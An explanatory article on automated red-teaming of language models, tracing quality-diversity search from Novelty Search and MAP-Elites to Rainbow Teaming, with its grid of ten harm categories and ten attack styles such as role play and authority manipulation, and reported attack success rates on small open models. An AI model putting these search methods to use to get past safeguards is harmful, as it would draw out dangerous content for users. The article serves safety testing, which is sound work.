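# MAP-Elites in the red-teaming of language models, and the limits of keeping one elite per cell

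## Red-teaming and the search for varied failures

Red-teaming a language model means testing it by looking for inputs that make it behave badly. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary search algorithm that sorts solutions into a grid by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. Since 2024, researchers have used it to generate prompts that draw harmful responses, with one cell for each combination of, for example, a type of harm and a style of attack. The grid encourages variety because one kind of attack cannot fill it. However, each cell holds only one prompt, so the algorithm discards any others that belong there.

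According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), red-teaming began in the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Testers of language models mainly use adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make the model give a harmful, false or otherwise unwanted response. Some automated methods find strings of nonsense characters that trigger such responses, but ordinary users rarely type those, and developers usually learn more from fluent questions that do the same.

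People can write adversarial prompts by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early red-teaming work. But writing prompts by hand is expensive and covers only the attacks the writers think of. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but had to take it down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

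### One language model tests another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of Tay. The researchers, working at DeepMind, used a "red" language model to write questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. A smaller model, which they had trained to recognise offensive text, scored each of the chatbot's answers.

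Later systems divide the work in much the same way. The target is the model under test, and the judge is the model that rates or compares the target's responses. A mutator, a language model that rewrites an existing prompt into a new candidate, often replaces the red model that writes from scratch. These three names come from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which applied MAP-Elites to adversarial prompts.

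Perez and colleagues first used a red model with no additional training. They gave it a one-line instruction to list questions to ask someone, and it produced half a million. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

They then tried to push the rate up with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. Here the reward was high when the classifier scored the chatbot's reply as offensive. To keep training from collapsing onto a single winning question, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the red model's starting point. The training loss was α times this penalty plus 1 − α times the reinforcement-learning loss, so a higher α favored variety over success. At α = 0.4 the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries. At α = 0.3 more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply,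 but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the red model had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

Those percentages describe a chatbot from 2022 and are no guide to current models, but more recent work still reports the narrowing. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe attackers trained by plain reinforcement learning as nearly deterministic. They blame the objective, because a search that maximises attack success stays in the regions where it already succeeds.

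A developer can learn little from successful attacks if most of them are alike. Of 1,000 questions from the α = 0.3 run, about 780 would concern invisibility. The developer would see the same weakness hundreds of times, could hide it with a crude word filter, and would learn little about the rest of the model's behaviour. The untrained red model had a low success rate but was the better diagnostic tool. When Perez and colleagues grouped its successful questions by wording, they found distinct kinds of failure, including tendencies to go along with dubious premises and to answer vulgarly when asked about embarrassing moments. They also listed 100 noun phrases in the generated questions that often led to offensive replies. Of these phrases, 35 did not appear in the human-written dataset they used for comparison.

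The second use of adversarial prompts is safety training, in which developers fine-tune a model on attacks paired with the responses it should have given. Near-copies of one attack are poor training data. Zhao and colleagues argue that broad data lets a model interpolate between situations it has met rather than extrapolate to new ones, as it must with narrow data. In their experiments, fine-tuning on more varied prompts produced safer models, although the prompts came from the method they were proposing.

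Their other argument seems stronger, because it does not depend on any particular method. A classifier's score is an imperfect measure of harm, and a person might find a response that scores 0.83 worse than one that scores 0.96. Past some threshold, a higher score is of little use to the developer, while a different attack can still expose something new. The search has to find prompts that work as well as differ from one another, because a thousand varied prompts that all draw refusals make a poor test set.

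### Searching by small changes

Researchers in evolutionary computation met this problem long before chatbots existed, and red-teaming has borrowed their vocabulary. A baker trying to improve a loaf can illustrate the terms. Each recipe is a *solution*, and the score a tasting panel gives it is its *fitness*. A small change to the recipe, such as more water or a longer rise, is a *mutation*. The old recipe is the *parent* and the altered one is the *offspring*. If the offspring scores higher, the baker starts from it next time.

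The bread improves until every small change to the white loaf makes it worse. The baker has then reached a *local optimum*, a solution better than everything close to it but perhaps much worse than the best bread possible. A sourdough might score higher, but the first attempts come out flat, the panel marks them down, and the baker goes back to white. Those flat loaves were *stepping stones*, poor solutions that could have led to good ones. Settling on one family of solutions before finding better ones is called *premature convergence*.

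In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, which describes MAP-Elites in detail, Mouret and Clune (2015) trace the problem to an assumption behind most such algorithms, that random changes to good solutions lead to better ones. This assumption fails when the search must pass through bad solutions to reach the best one. They write that encouraging diversity often helps, but searches still tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions.

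When MAP-Elites is applied to red-teaming, each solution is a prompt, a mutator varies it, and fitness usually measures how unsafe the target's response is. Perez and colleagues trained a model rather than evolving prompts, so their case is an analogy, but the model's repeated questions about invisibility look very much like premature convergence.

### Dropping the objective, then restoring it locally

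Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed a drastic cure. Their algorithm, Novelty Search, ignores fitness altogether and rewards a solution only for behaving differently from those before it. The measure of novelty is the average distance to the nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new solution, μ₁ to μₖ are the k solutions whose behaviour is most like its own, and the distance is any measure of difference that suits the task. The algorithm looks for these neighbours in both the current population and an archive of solutions that were highly novel when they first appeared. A solution scores higher the more its behaviour differs from that of its neighbours.

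They tested the idea on a simulated robot in two mazes. An ordinary search rewarded the robot for finishing close to the goal, while Novelty Search rewarded it only for finishing where no earlier robot had finished. The harder maze had dead ends that led close to the goal. In that maze, the ordinary search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection of parents in 4, and Novelty Search in 39.

But when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls, so that the robot could wander off into empty space, Novelty Search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 solved by the ordinary search. Outside the maze, the robot could always stop somewhere new without learning anything about the corridors. Language is more like that open space than the walled maze, because there is always another untried sentence, and nearly all such sentences are harmless.

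Selection therefore had to include quality in some form. In a second paper, *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved virtual creatures that differed in height, mass and number of active joints, with distance travelled as fitness. Selecting for novelty alone filled the space with varied bodies that could not move. Selecting for fitness alone generally converged on one body plan, as did selecting for a mixture of novelty and fitness measured across the whole population.

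Their remedy was to make each creature's competition score the number of its 15 nearest neighbours in body shape that it could outrun. A tall, light creature then had to beat only others of similar build, rather than squat, heavy ones with a natural advantage. A typical run kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged movers in the same population. However, the version with global competition produced the fittest single creature, because less of the search goes to the best niche when a population of fixed size explores many.

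Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, defined a field by that trade. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. It treats every region of the space of behaviours as equally important and looks for the best solution in each. In red-teaming, a moderately effective attack in a neglected category of harm is therefore worth keeping, even if many stronger ones exist elsewhere. With local competition, niches emerge from whichever solutions happen to be neighbours, whereas MAP-Elites fixes them in advance as the cells of a grid. The best solution found so far in a cell is its elite.

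### Four measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested prompts that draw a response judged unsafe. An ASR means little without its counting rule, which varies between papers and sometimes within one. In their main experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues report the share of prompts in the archive that elicit unsafe responses. In another test, they generate four responses to each prompt and count a success if any of the four is harmful. A prompt that elicits a harmful response 30% of the time would succeed in that second test about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming the four responses are independent.

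Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, so 80 filled cells in a grid of 100 give 80% coverage. It doesn't measure how good the solutions are.

The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues use as their main measure, is the sum of the fitness of all the elites, with empty cells counting as zero. A grid of four cells, one empty and three with elites of fitness 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, has a QD-score of 2.0. The score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves the elite in an old one. Its scale depends on the grid and the fitness function. In one of their mazes, with 1,024 cells and a top fitness of 1,000, the maximum score was 1,024,000.

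Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set share wording, and a lower score means the set is more varied. It was introduced in *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, and builds on BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. A set's self-BLEU is the average of the scores each text gets against all the others. For example, three prompts that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 against the other two have a self-BLEU of 0.6. Because the score depends on how many texts there are to match against, comparing sets of different sizes can mislead. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) handles this by drawing 100 random subsets of equal size from each set and averaging their scores.

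## How MAP-Elites fills its grid

Roboticists used MAP-Elites before anyone had described it in full. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) used it to collect many different ways for a robot to walk. Mouret and Clune wrote up the algorithm the following year because other researchers kept asking for a description they could cite and implement. The name stands for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". In biology, a phenotype is the finished organism, as opposed to the genome that encodes it.

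### The loop

The user begins by choosing two functions. The fitness function f(x) returns one number for how good the solution x is. The descriptor function b(x) returns the characteristics in which the user wants variety. In Mouret and Clune's example, x is the blueprint of a robot, f(x) is the robot's speed, and b(x) lists its height, weight and energy use per metre. The user then divides each characteristic into ranges, and every combination of ranges is a cell. Ten ranges for each of three characteristics would make 1,000 cells. The number of ranges depends mostly on the computing power available, since a finer grid spreads the same number of evaluations over more cells.

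The algorithm varies blueprints but cannot aim them at a particular cell. A robot must be built or simulated before its cell is known. Many blueprints may lead to the same cell, and some cells may have no blueprint, because physics may rule out a robot of that height and weight. Mouret and Clune point out that if one could move directly from cell to cell, MAP-Elites would be unnecessary, because an exhaustive search of the grid would suffice.

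MAP-Elites starts with G random solutions. It places each one in the cell that b(x) assigns and, if two share a cell, keeps the fitter one. The algorithm then repeats a cycle. It picks a filled cell uniformly at random and makes an altered copy of its elite, using mutation or crossover, which combines parts of two parents. It then computes the offspring's fitness and its descriptor, which determines the offspring's cell. If that cell is empty, the algorithm stores the offspring there. If the cell already has an elite, the offspring replaces that elite only if the offspring has higher fitness. Otherwise the algorithm discards the offspring.

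```
archive ← empty grid
for each of I rounds:
    if this is one of the first G rounds:
        x ← a random solution
    else:
        parent ← the elite of a random filled cell
        x ← a random variation of parent
    c ← the cell that contains b(x)
    if c is empty, or f(x) > f(elite of c):
        elite of c ← x
return archive
```

The loop stops when the budget runs out or the archive reaches a target, such as a set share of filled cells. The comparison in the second-to-last step is strict, so the old elite stays if the scores tie. Mouret and Clune's pseudocode uses the same strict test, although the comment beside it describes a test that a tied candidate would pass. The difference matters when a fitness function can return only a few distinct scores.

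### Nine cells by hand

Suppose the robots have two descriptors. Height is short (under 50 cm), medium (50 to 100 cm) or tall (over 100 cm), and weight is light (under 5 kg), medium (5 to 10 kg) or heavy (over 10 kg). That makes nine cells. Fitness is speed in metres per second.

The run starts with three random robots. Robot A is 40 cm tall and weighs 3 kg, so it takes the short, light cell, with a speed of 0.5 m/s. Robot B is 70 cm tall and weighs 8 kg, so it takes the cell in the middle of the grid, with a speed of 0.6 m/s. Robot C is 45 cm tall and weighs 4 kg, which puts it in the same cell as A. It is slower than A, at 0.3 m/s, so the algorithm discards it. Two cells now hold a robot, and the QD-score is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

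Six offspring follow.

| Offspring | Parent | Height, weight | Cell | Speed | Result | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | 60 cm, 4 kg | medium height, light | 0.4 | fills an empty cell | 1.5 |
| E | B | 75 cm, 8.5 kg | medium height, medium weight | 0.5 | rejected, B is faster | 1.5 |
| F | D | 120 cm, 4 kg | tall, light | 0.9 | fills an empty cell | 2.4 |
| G | F | 90 cm, 4.5 kg | medium height, light | 0.8 | replaces D | 2.8 |
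| H | B | 80 cm, 14 kg | medium height, heavy | 0.2 | fills an empty cell | 3.0 |
| I | G | 85 cm, 6 kg | medium height, medium weight | 0.7 | replaces B | 3.1 |

The archive then looks like this:

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | F, 0.9 | empty | empty |
| Medium height | G, 0.8 | I, 0.7 | H, 0.2 |
| Short | A, 0.5 | empty | empty |

Five of the nine cells hold a robot, so coverage is about 56%. The QD-score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.1. If fitness values are fixed and non-negative, neither number can fall, because the algorithm only fills empty cells or replaces a robot with a fitter one.

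Robot D was slower than both robots in the archive when it arrived, so a search for the single fastest robot would have discarded it. MAP-Elites kept D because its cell was empty, and D became a stepping stone to F, its first offspring and the fastest robot in the run. D had already produced F when G replaced it.

The algorithm rejected robot E because its cell already held a faster robot. E moved at 0.5 m/s, more than twice as fast as H, but the algorithm kept H because it had no rival of the same build. E will never be a parent, so the run provides no evidence of whether its offspring would have been any good.

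### Why one occupant

Mouret and Clune meant MAP-Elites to be a simpler successor to Novelty Search with Local Competition, in which Lehman and Stanley's virtual creatures competed against their 15 nearest neighbours. Most of their reasons for the new design come from comparing the two algorithms.

The most obvious advantage of MAP-Elites is speed. The older algorithm computes distances between its solutions in every generation to find nearest neighbours, and for n solutions this work grows in proportion to n log n. MAP-Elites looks up the occupant of one cell, which takes the same time however large the archive is. The saving matters little when evaluation is slow, as it is with language models, which take far longer to write a response than a computer takes to compare a few hundred stored prompts.

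A second advantage is that a solution competes only with others like it, because each cell's boundaries stay where the user set them. In Novelty Search with Local Competition, a creature's 15 nearest neighbours may include completely different bodies early in a run, when there are few creatures. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) uses MAP-Elites partly because the older algorithm's niches differ from one run to the next.

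Mouret and Clune put the most weight on MAP-Elites being steadier than Novelty Search with Local Competition, which can store many solutions in the same region. As solutions accumulate there, the reward for novelty pushes the search towards emptier regions. Once those fill, the first region looks sparse again and the search drifts back. The competition for quality also shifts, because each solution is scored against its neighbours but those scores are then compared across the whole population. The search therefore concentrates wherever a solution is furthest ahead of its neighbours at that moment. In MAP-Elites, every filled cell has the same chance of supplying the next parent throughout the run, and only the set of filled cells and the quality of their elites change.

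MAP-Elites also uses its archive as its population, whereas the older algorithm kept the two separate. It removes several settings that the user had to choose carefully.

These are good reasons to prefer a grid to a shifting neighbourhood, but much weaker reasons to keep only one solution per cell. An archive with five places per cell would still have fixed cell boundaries and quick lookup, and it could still choose all cells equally often. Mouret and Clune did not test such an archive. Their experiments compare MAP-Elites with algorithms that differ from it in several ways at once, so they can't show how much the limit of one solution per cell contributes.

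### The experiments of 2015

They ran the algorithm on three problems and used four measures. Global performance is the fitness of a run's single best solution, divided by the best that any method found in any run. The next two look at every cell. Let m(c) be the fitness of a run's elite in cell c, and M(c) the highest fitness that any run of any method reached in that cell. Then:

global reliability = the average of m(c) / M(c) over all cells that at least one run filled

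precision = the average of m(c) / M(c) over the cells that this run filled

A cell that the run left empty counts as zero for reliability and is excluded from precision. For example, a run that fills half of the fillable cells, each to 80% of the best known fitness, has a precision of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. For the fourth measure, coverage, Mouret and Clune divide the number of cells the run filled by the number that at least one run filled, rather than by all the cells in the grid, so that cells that are impossible to fill do not count against a method. They regard reliability as the most important of the four measures for an algorithm of this kind. Reliability resembles the QD-score, but corrects for the fact that high fitness is easier to reach in some cells than in others.

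The first problem used small neural networks that take input from an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each network has to detect whether there is an object on both the left and the right side, and its fitness is the share of the 256 possible patterns it classifies correctly. The descriptors were the network's total connection cost, which rises with the length of its connections, and its modularity, which is how much the connections cluster into separate groups. The final map had 512 × 512 cells, or 262,144.

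Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites and three controls 20 times each. The controls were a traditional evolutionary algorithm that selected for fitness alone, Novelty Search with Local Competition, and random sampling. To make the comparison fair, they recorded every network that each control evaluated and afterwards kept the best one per cell. MAP-Elites scored significantly higher than all three controls on all four measures (p < 0.0000001). It even beat the traditional algorithm at finding the single best network, which was that algorithm's only goal. They think the retina problem is deceptive, so a search without any pressure for diversity gets stuck on solutions that look good but don't lead to better ones.

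The paper is inconsistent about how much computation this took. The main text gives 10,000 evaluations, which could fill at most 4% of the map. The methods section gives 10,000 iterations in batches of 2,000, or about 20 million evaluations, which is surely correct.

In the second problem, the solutions were simulated soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes, each muscle, soft tissue or stiff "bone". Fitness was the distance a robot covered in ten simulated seconds. Earlier work with the same simulator had produced robots that rarely used bone, despite the researchers' efforts to change this, and most of the bodies in a single run looked alike. Mouret and Clune used a map of 128 × 128 cells with two descriptors, the share of bone in the body and the share of the space that the body filled. The controls were an evolutionary algorithm that selected for distance alone and another that selected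 for both distance and diversity.

MAP-Elites had significantly better coverage and reliability than both (p < 0.002), but its best single robot was not significantly better or worse, and its precision was significantly worse (p < 0.01). In the cells it filled, its robots tended to fall further short of the best known for each cell. One of its maps contained a quick, flexible two-legged robot that the researchers compared to a rabbit and, further along the same column, a slow one like a turtle with a massive shell.

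The likely cause is that MAP-Elites spreads its evaluations over the whole map. From the settings listed, a run made about 1.4 million evaluations, or roughly 88 for each of the map's 16,384 cells, while the controls used the same number on a handful of cells. Mouret and Clune also note that the best known robot in most cells came from another MAP-Elites run, because the controls seldom reached those cells, so each run was compared mostly with other runs of the same algorithm. They expect longer runs to close the gap, but they did not test this. They launched ten runs of each method, but only eight of MAP-Elites, seven of the first control and five of the second finished in time, so the samples were also small.

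The third experiment used a real arm, built from three motors joined by flexible washing-machine drain pipes. A camera tracked the tip. The single descriptor was the tip's horizontal position, divided into 64 cells, and fitness was the tip's height. With 640 evaluations, or ten per cell, MAP-Elites found high positions across the whole range. Random sampling and a systematic search over the joint angles did about as well where the task was easy but worse in the middle of the range, and the systematic search found few points at the hard end. The numbers conflict here too, since the methods section gives 420 evaluations instead of 640. Mouret and Clune report no statistical test, saying the data are too preliminary for one.

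They said much the same of the whole paper. In a note at the top, they call it a preliminary draft that they would not normally have posted and say they will redo all the experiments. Every experiment used a version of the algorithm that can start with large cells and subdivide them during the run, so none of the results comes from the simple loop that most people now mean by MAP-Elites.

The earlier paper *Robots that can adapt like animals* compared MAP-Elites with a method that generates walking controllers at random and keeps the best one in each cell. Both methods stored one controller per cell, but only MAP-Elites bred new controllers from the stored ones. After 20 million evaluations, its fastest gait reached 0.40 m/s, against 0.21 m/s for random sampling, and it had filled more cells. So the grid alone does not explain the performance, much of which comes from using the elites as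 parents.

Filling the grid takes many evaluations. In later lecture slides, Clune reports 40 million for one map of about 13,000 gaits, or about 3,000 per gait. A simulator can run that many, but it is harder with language models, because each evaluation requires generating at least one response and judging it.

### Parents from other cells

MAP-Elites differs from thousands of separate searches run side by side mainly because a parent in one cell can produce an elite in another. Mouret and Clune examined this on the retina networks by drawing an arrow from each parent's position on the map to that of the elite it produced. Most elites came from the same region as their parent, typically within a fifth of the map's width, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across. But many of the best elites came from a good network a moderate distance away rather than from an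 adjacent cell.

Over many generations these moderate steps add up. The researchers traced the full ancestry of four elites back to the same random network and found that the lineages had passed through many different regions of the map. A search confined to the final region would probably have missed those routes.

In goal switching, a solution evolves through competition in one cell until a variation of it belongs in another cell and beats the elite there. *AI-GAs* (2019), a paper about algorithms that would generate artificial intelligence largely by themselves, compares this to the microwave oven, which cooks food with technology that engineers had developed for radar. The replaced elite may have been stuck on a local optimum, and a solution that evolved elsewhere can get past it.

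The term comes from a 2015 study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who evolved pictures. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (Lehman, Risi and Clune, 2016) describes the set-up and reuses it for sculptures. The grid has 1,000 cells, one for each kind of object that an image-recognition network can recognise, such as a banana or a basketball. A picture's fitness in a cell is the network's confidence that it shows that cell's object. Each new picture gets a confidence score for every object, so it competes in all the cells at once and may replace the best picture so far in several of them.

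Nguyen and colleagues counted a goal switch whenever a new champion in one class was the offspring of a champion in another. In their runs, 17.9% of new champions were goal switches. Later work on sound found much higher rates. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) reports an average of 34.3 new champions per class over a run, of which 21.7, or 63.2%, had a parent from a different class. In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) sorted sounds by measured acoustic properties and found that nearly every new elite came from another cell. They attributed the many switches partly to redrawing the grid during the run, which moves existing sounds into new cells.

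The rate of switching depends a good deal on how finely the user divides the grid, because in a fine grid almost any mutation puts the offspring in a different cell from its parent. A high rate therefore does not by itself show that switching helps. In the nine-cell example, all five offspring that entered the archive had a parent in a different cell because the example has narrow ranges and large mutations.

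Better evidence comes from a direct comparison in the picture study. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites found better solutions in the cells than a separate search for each cell did. *AI-GAs* adds that a good new design in one class quickly spread to many others, where it became the starting point for further changes. It also offers the guess that switching would be common between similar niches and rare or absent between very different ones. If so, the benefit depends on whether the cells of a grid have enough in common.

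*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) argues that the elites of a map probably have similar genomes, even though their behaviours vary widely. In nature, too, successful species of very different kinds have many things in common. If the elites' genomes are similar, a small change to one elite has a fair chance of producing a good solution for another cell, and a far better chance than a random genome has.

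### What they left for later

Mouret and Clune acknowledge that the algorithm cannot add new kinds of cell during a run, so it will never return a type of solution that the user did not provide for. The variants they list for future research include restricting crossover to parents that are near each other on the map, so that tall, thin robots breed with other tall, thin robots.

MAP-Elites can also choose parents non-uniformly, favouring, say, cells with empty neighbours, though the first attempts at this did no better than uniform choice. Lehman and colleagues tried a different bias for their sculptures. Every cell has a counter, starting at 10, that sets its relative chance of supplying the next parent. The counter drops by one each time an offspring from that cell fails to displace anything, and returns to 10 when an offspring succeeds. The search therefore spends less time on cells whose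 elites have stopped producing successful offspring.

The first item on Mouret and Clune's list is to store more than one genome in each cell, "to promote diversity". They give no details and report no experiment with it.

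## Rainbow Teaming: MAP-Elites applied to adversarial prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming in 2024 with a method called Rainbow Teaming. They kept the grid and the limit of one elite per cell but changed most of the rest of the algorithm. The method requires only sending prompts to the target and reading its responses, which an ordinary user can do. Most of the team worked at Meta, which also made several of the models they attacked.

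The idea came from work on games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the thesis of Rainbow Teaming's lead author, Mikayel Samvelyan, describes an earlier system, MADRID, that used quality-diversity search to find situations in which strong game-playing agents made mistakes. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts instead.

The team wanted variety, and they also expected many prompts to be stepping stones to others. An attack that gets a model to help plan a crime may need only small changes to get help with hacking. If so, a success in one cell can lead to successes in others, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures.

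### What changed

The grid for the safety experiments has 100 cells, formed from ten risk categories and ten attack styles, or manners of asking. The risk categories are violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud and scams, hacking, and terrorism. The attack styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios, and uncommon dialects.

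| | MAP-Elites | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | anything with a fitness and a descriptor, such as a robot | a prompt |
| Parent | elite of a random filled cell | elite of a random filled cell |
| Offspring's cell | measured once the offspring exists | chosen before the offspring exists |
| Variation | random change | a language model rewrites the parent to suit the chosen cell |
| Replacement | the offspring has a higher fitness score | a judge prefers the offspring's result |
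| Places per cell | one | one |

Rainbow Teaming departs most from MAP-Elites in how an offspring gets its cell. MAP-Elites cannot produce an offspring for a chosen cell, and Mouret and Clune thought that if it could, an exhaustive search would do just as well. A language model can do this at least roughly, since it can follow an instruction to write about fraud in slang. But the target model will probably refuse the resulting prompt. Finding one that works is still hard, so evolution is still useful.

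Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell in advance. It removes the need for a classifier, which could make mistakes, to sort finished prompts into cells. It keeps the search from missing whole categories that the mutator seldom writes about unless instructed to. It also lets the search concentrate on cells where the archive is still weak. The drawback is that the algorithm assumes, without checking, that each prompt belongs in its intended cell.

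### One iteration from start to finish

At the start of a run, the mutator writes prompts from scratch for the risk categories and then rewrites them in the various attack styles. After this setup, every iteration uses the same procedure, which Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate with a parent prompt from the cell for criminal planning and role play.

The algorithm draws this parent uniformly at random from the archive, as MAP-Elites does. It then draws a different cell as the target, here the one for fraud and scams with misspellings. The mutator, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, rewrites the prompt once for each feature. The first rewrite changes the subject from criminal planning to fraud, and the second adds misspellings. The researchers withheld the mutator's instructions to prevent misuse.

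The algorithm next measures the similarity between the candidate and its parent with a BLEU score, and drops the candidate if the score is 0.6 or more. This removes about 24% of candidates before they reach the target. Without the filter, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts in the archive became far more alike. The filter compares a candidate only with its parent, so the candidate could still closely resemble a prompt in another cell.

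The target then responds to the surviving candidate. If the chosen cell is empty, the algorithm stores the candidate there even if the target refused. Otherwise the judge, which is also a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, compares the new response with the response to the cell's current elite and decides which is more unsafe. The judge doesn't see the prompts. Because a language model may favour whichever response comes first, the algorithm repeats the comparison several times, swapping the order, and takes a majority vote. The winning prompt occupies the cell, and the algorithm discards the other.

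Any candidate can enter an empty cell, so an archive could reach 100% coverage even if the target model refused every prompt in it. A developer therefore learns very little from coverage in this experiment, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the useful measure.

The algorithm stores a fitness score for each cell, which is the probability that the response is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. It uses this score only to choose which cells to target, not to decide replacements. Because the judge and Llama Guard assess harm separately, the judge may prefer a response that Llama Guard rates as less likely to be unsafe, which lowers the cell's recorded fitness. The QD-score can therefore fall, which cannot happen in ordinary MAP-Elites with fixed scores.

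### Choosing the cell to aim for

Samvelyan and colleagues write that they bias the choice of cell towards those with low fitness, to avoid spending iterations where they already have effective prompts. Their pseudocode draws cell z with a probability given by

p(z) ∝ exp(F[z] / t)

where F[z] is the fitness recorded for the cell and t is a temperature, a setting that controls how strong the bias is. A comment beside the line reads "Bias towards low fitness archive cells". But the exponential grows with F, so the printed formula favours cells with high fitness. To match the comment it needs a minus sign:

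p(z) ∝ exp(−F[z] / t)

The version that Samvelyan and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same formula next to the same comment, and so does *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* a year later. So this doesn't look like a slip confined to one draft.

The sign matters a lot because the temperature is low. At t = 0.1, the team's listed setting, two cells with fitness 0.2 and 0.9 differ in weight by a factor of exp(0.7 / 0.1) = exp(7), or about 1,100. With the minus sign, the search targets the weak cell about 1,100 times as often as the strong one. Without it, the search favors the strong cell by the same factor. At t = 1, the factor would be only about 2.

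Suppose 90 of the 100 cells have a fitness of 0.9 and the other ten have 0.2. The ten weak cells would get 10% of the attempts under a uniform choice, over 99% with the minus sign, and about 0.01% with the printed formula. Anyone who implements the formula as printed therefore gets a very different search. The experiments probably used the minus sign, because a search that so rarely tried its weak cells would have trouble reaching the reported success rates.

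Even the corrected rule can concentrate most attempts on one cell. If 99 cells have reached 0.9 and one is stuck at 0.1 because the target handles that kind of request well, that cell attracts about 97% of further attempts. Lehman and colleagues, in their work on evolving sculptures, used nearly the opposite policy: a cell whose offspring kept failing became less likely to supply a parent. Their rule affects where parents come from and this one affects where offspring go, so the two could be combined. Persistence is useful because developers care about the hard cells, but the mutator may be unable to write an effective prompt for some of them, and the rule has no provision for abandoning a cell.

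### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The main experiment ran for 2,000 iterations against each of four small models and produced archives of 100 prompts. With GPT-4 classifying responses as safe or unsafe, Samvelyan and colleagues report an ASR, averaged over three runs, of about 92% on both Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.5. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-chat were little safer, also ending at 90% or more. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, the search started from human-written attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had released, and those two larger models ended at 84% and 87%.

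The team also used Llama Guard to count successful attacks and got similar results, although its rule was narrower. GPT-4 counted any unsafe response, while Llama Guard counted a response only if it was harmful in the category of the prompt's own cell. Under Llama Guard's rule, an explanation of how to hack a laptop would not count as a success in a self-harm cell.

These rates are for models running without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer can place before the user's message. With the safety-focused system prompt that Meta originally released for Llama 2-chat 7B, the model's ASR fell to 51% as measured with GPT-4 and 74% with Llama Guard. Meta had already retired that prompt because it made the model refuse harmless questions.

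The rates also depend on how much freedom the search has. In a separate test, the team replaced the ten broad risk categories with 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public collection. With ten attack styles for each behaviour, the search produced 1,000 prompts. The team compared it with PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model repeatedly refines attacks on one behaviour at a time, and gave PAIR the same mutator and 2,000 prompts.

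| | PAIR, same mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, by Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours drawn out, by Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Successful prompts, by JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours drawn out, by JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming was clearly the better of the two. But 66 successes in 1,000 is only 6.6%, even though each prompt had four chances to draw a harmful response, and the benchmark's own classifier accepted only eight. The main experiment tests whether the search can find something unsafe within a broad category, so it can settle on whatever is easiest to elicit from the target, whereas JailbreakBench specifies the behaviour in advance. A 92% ASR therefore does not mean that the target would comply with 92% of the harmful requests a person might make.

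Later work reports much lower rates, though with different set-ups. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) ran Rainbow Teaming as a baseline for their successor to it, *RainbowPlus*. The baseline reached an ASR of 54.36% on Ministral-8B with starting prompts from one dataset, and only 2.84% on Gemma-2-9b with another. Their mutator had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and they ran 1,000 iterations instead of 2,000. They also stood to benefit from a weak baseline. Their numbers are therefore a poor test of the 2024 results, but they show how little of an ASR is due to the search algorithm alone. A small mutator may be unable to write the prompts that a good archive needs.

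*PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses RainbowPlus as a baseline and reports that it succeeds 11% of the time on GPT-4o, 19% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, by the lower of the paper's two measures of success. Those targets are no longer current either. The figures above 90% are best read as showing how easily this kind of search could break small open models in 2024.

### Two baselines

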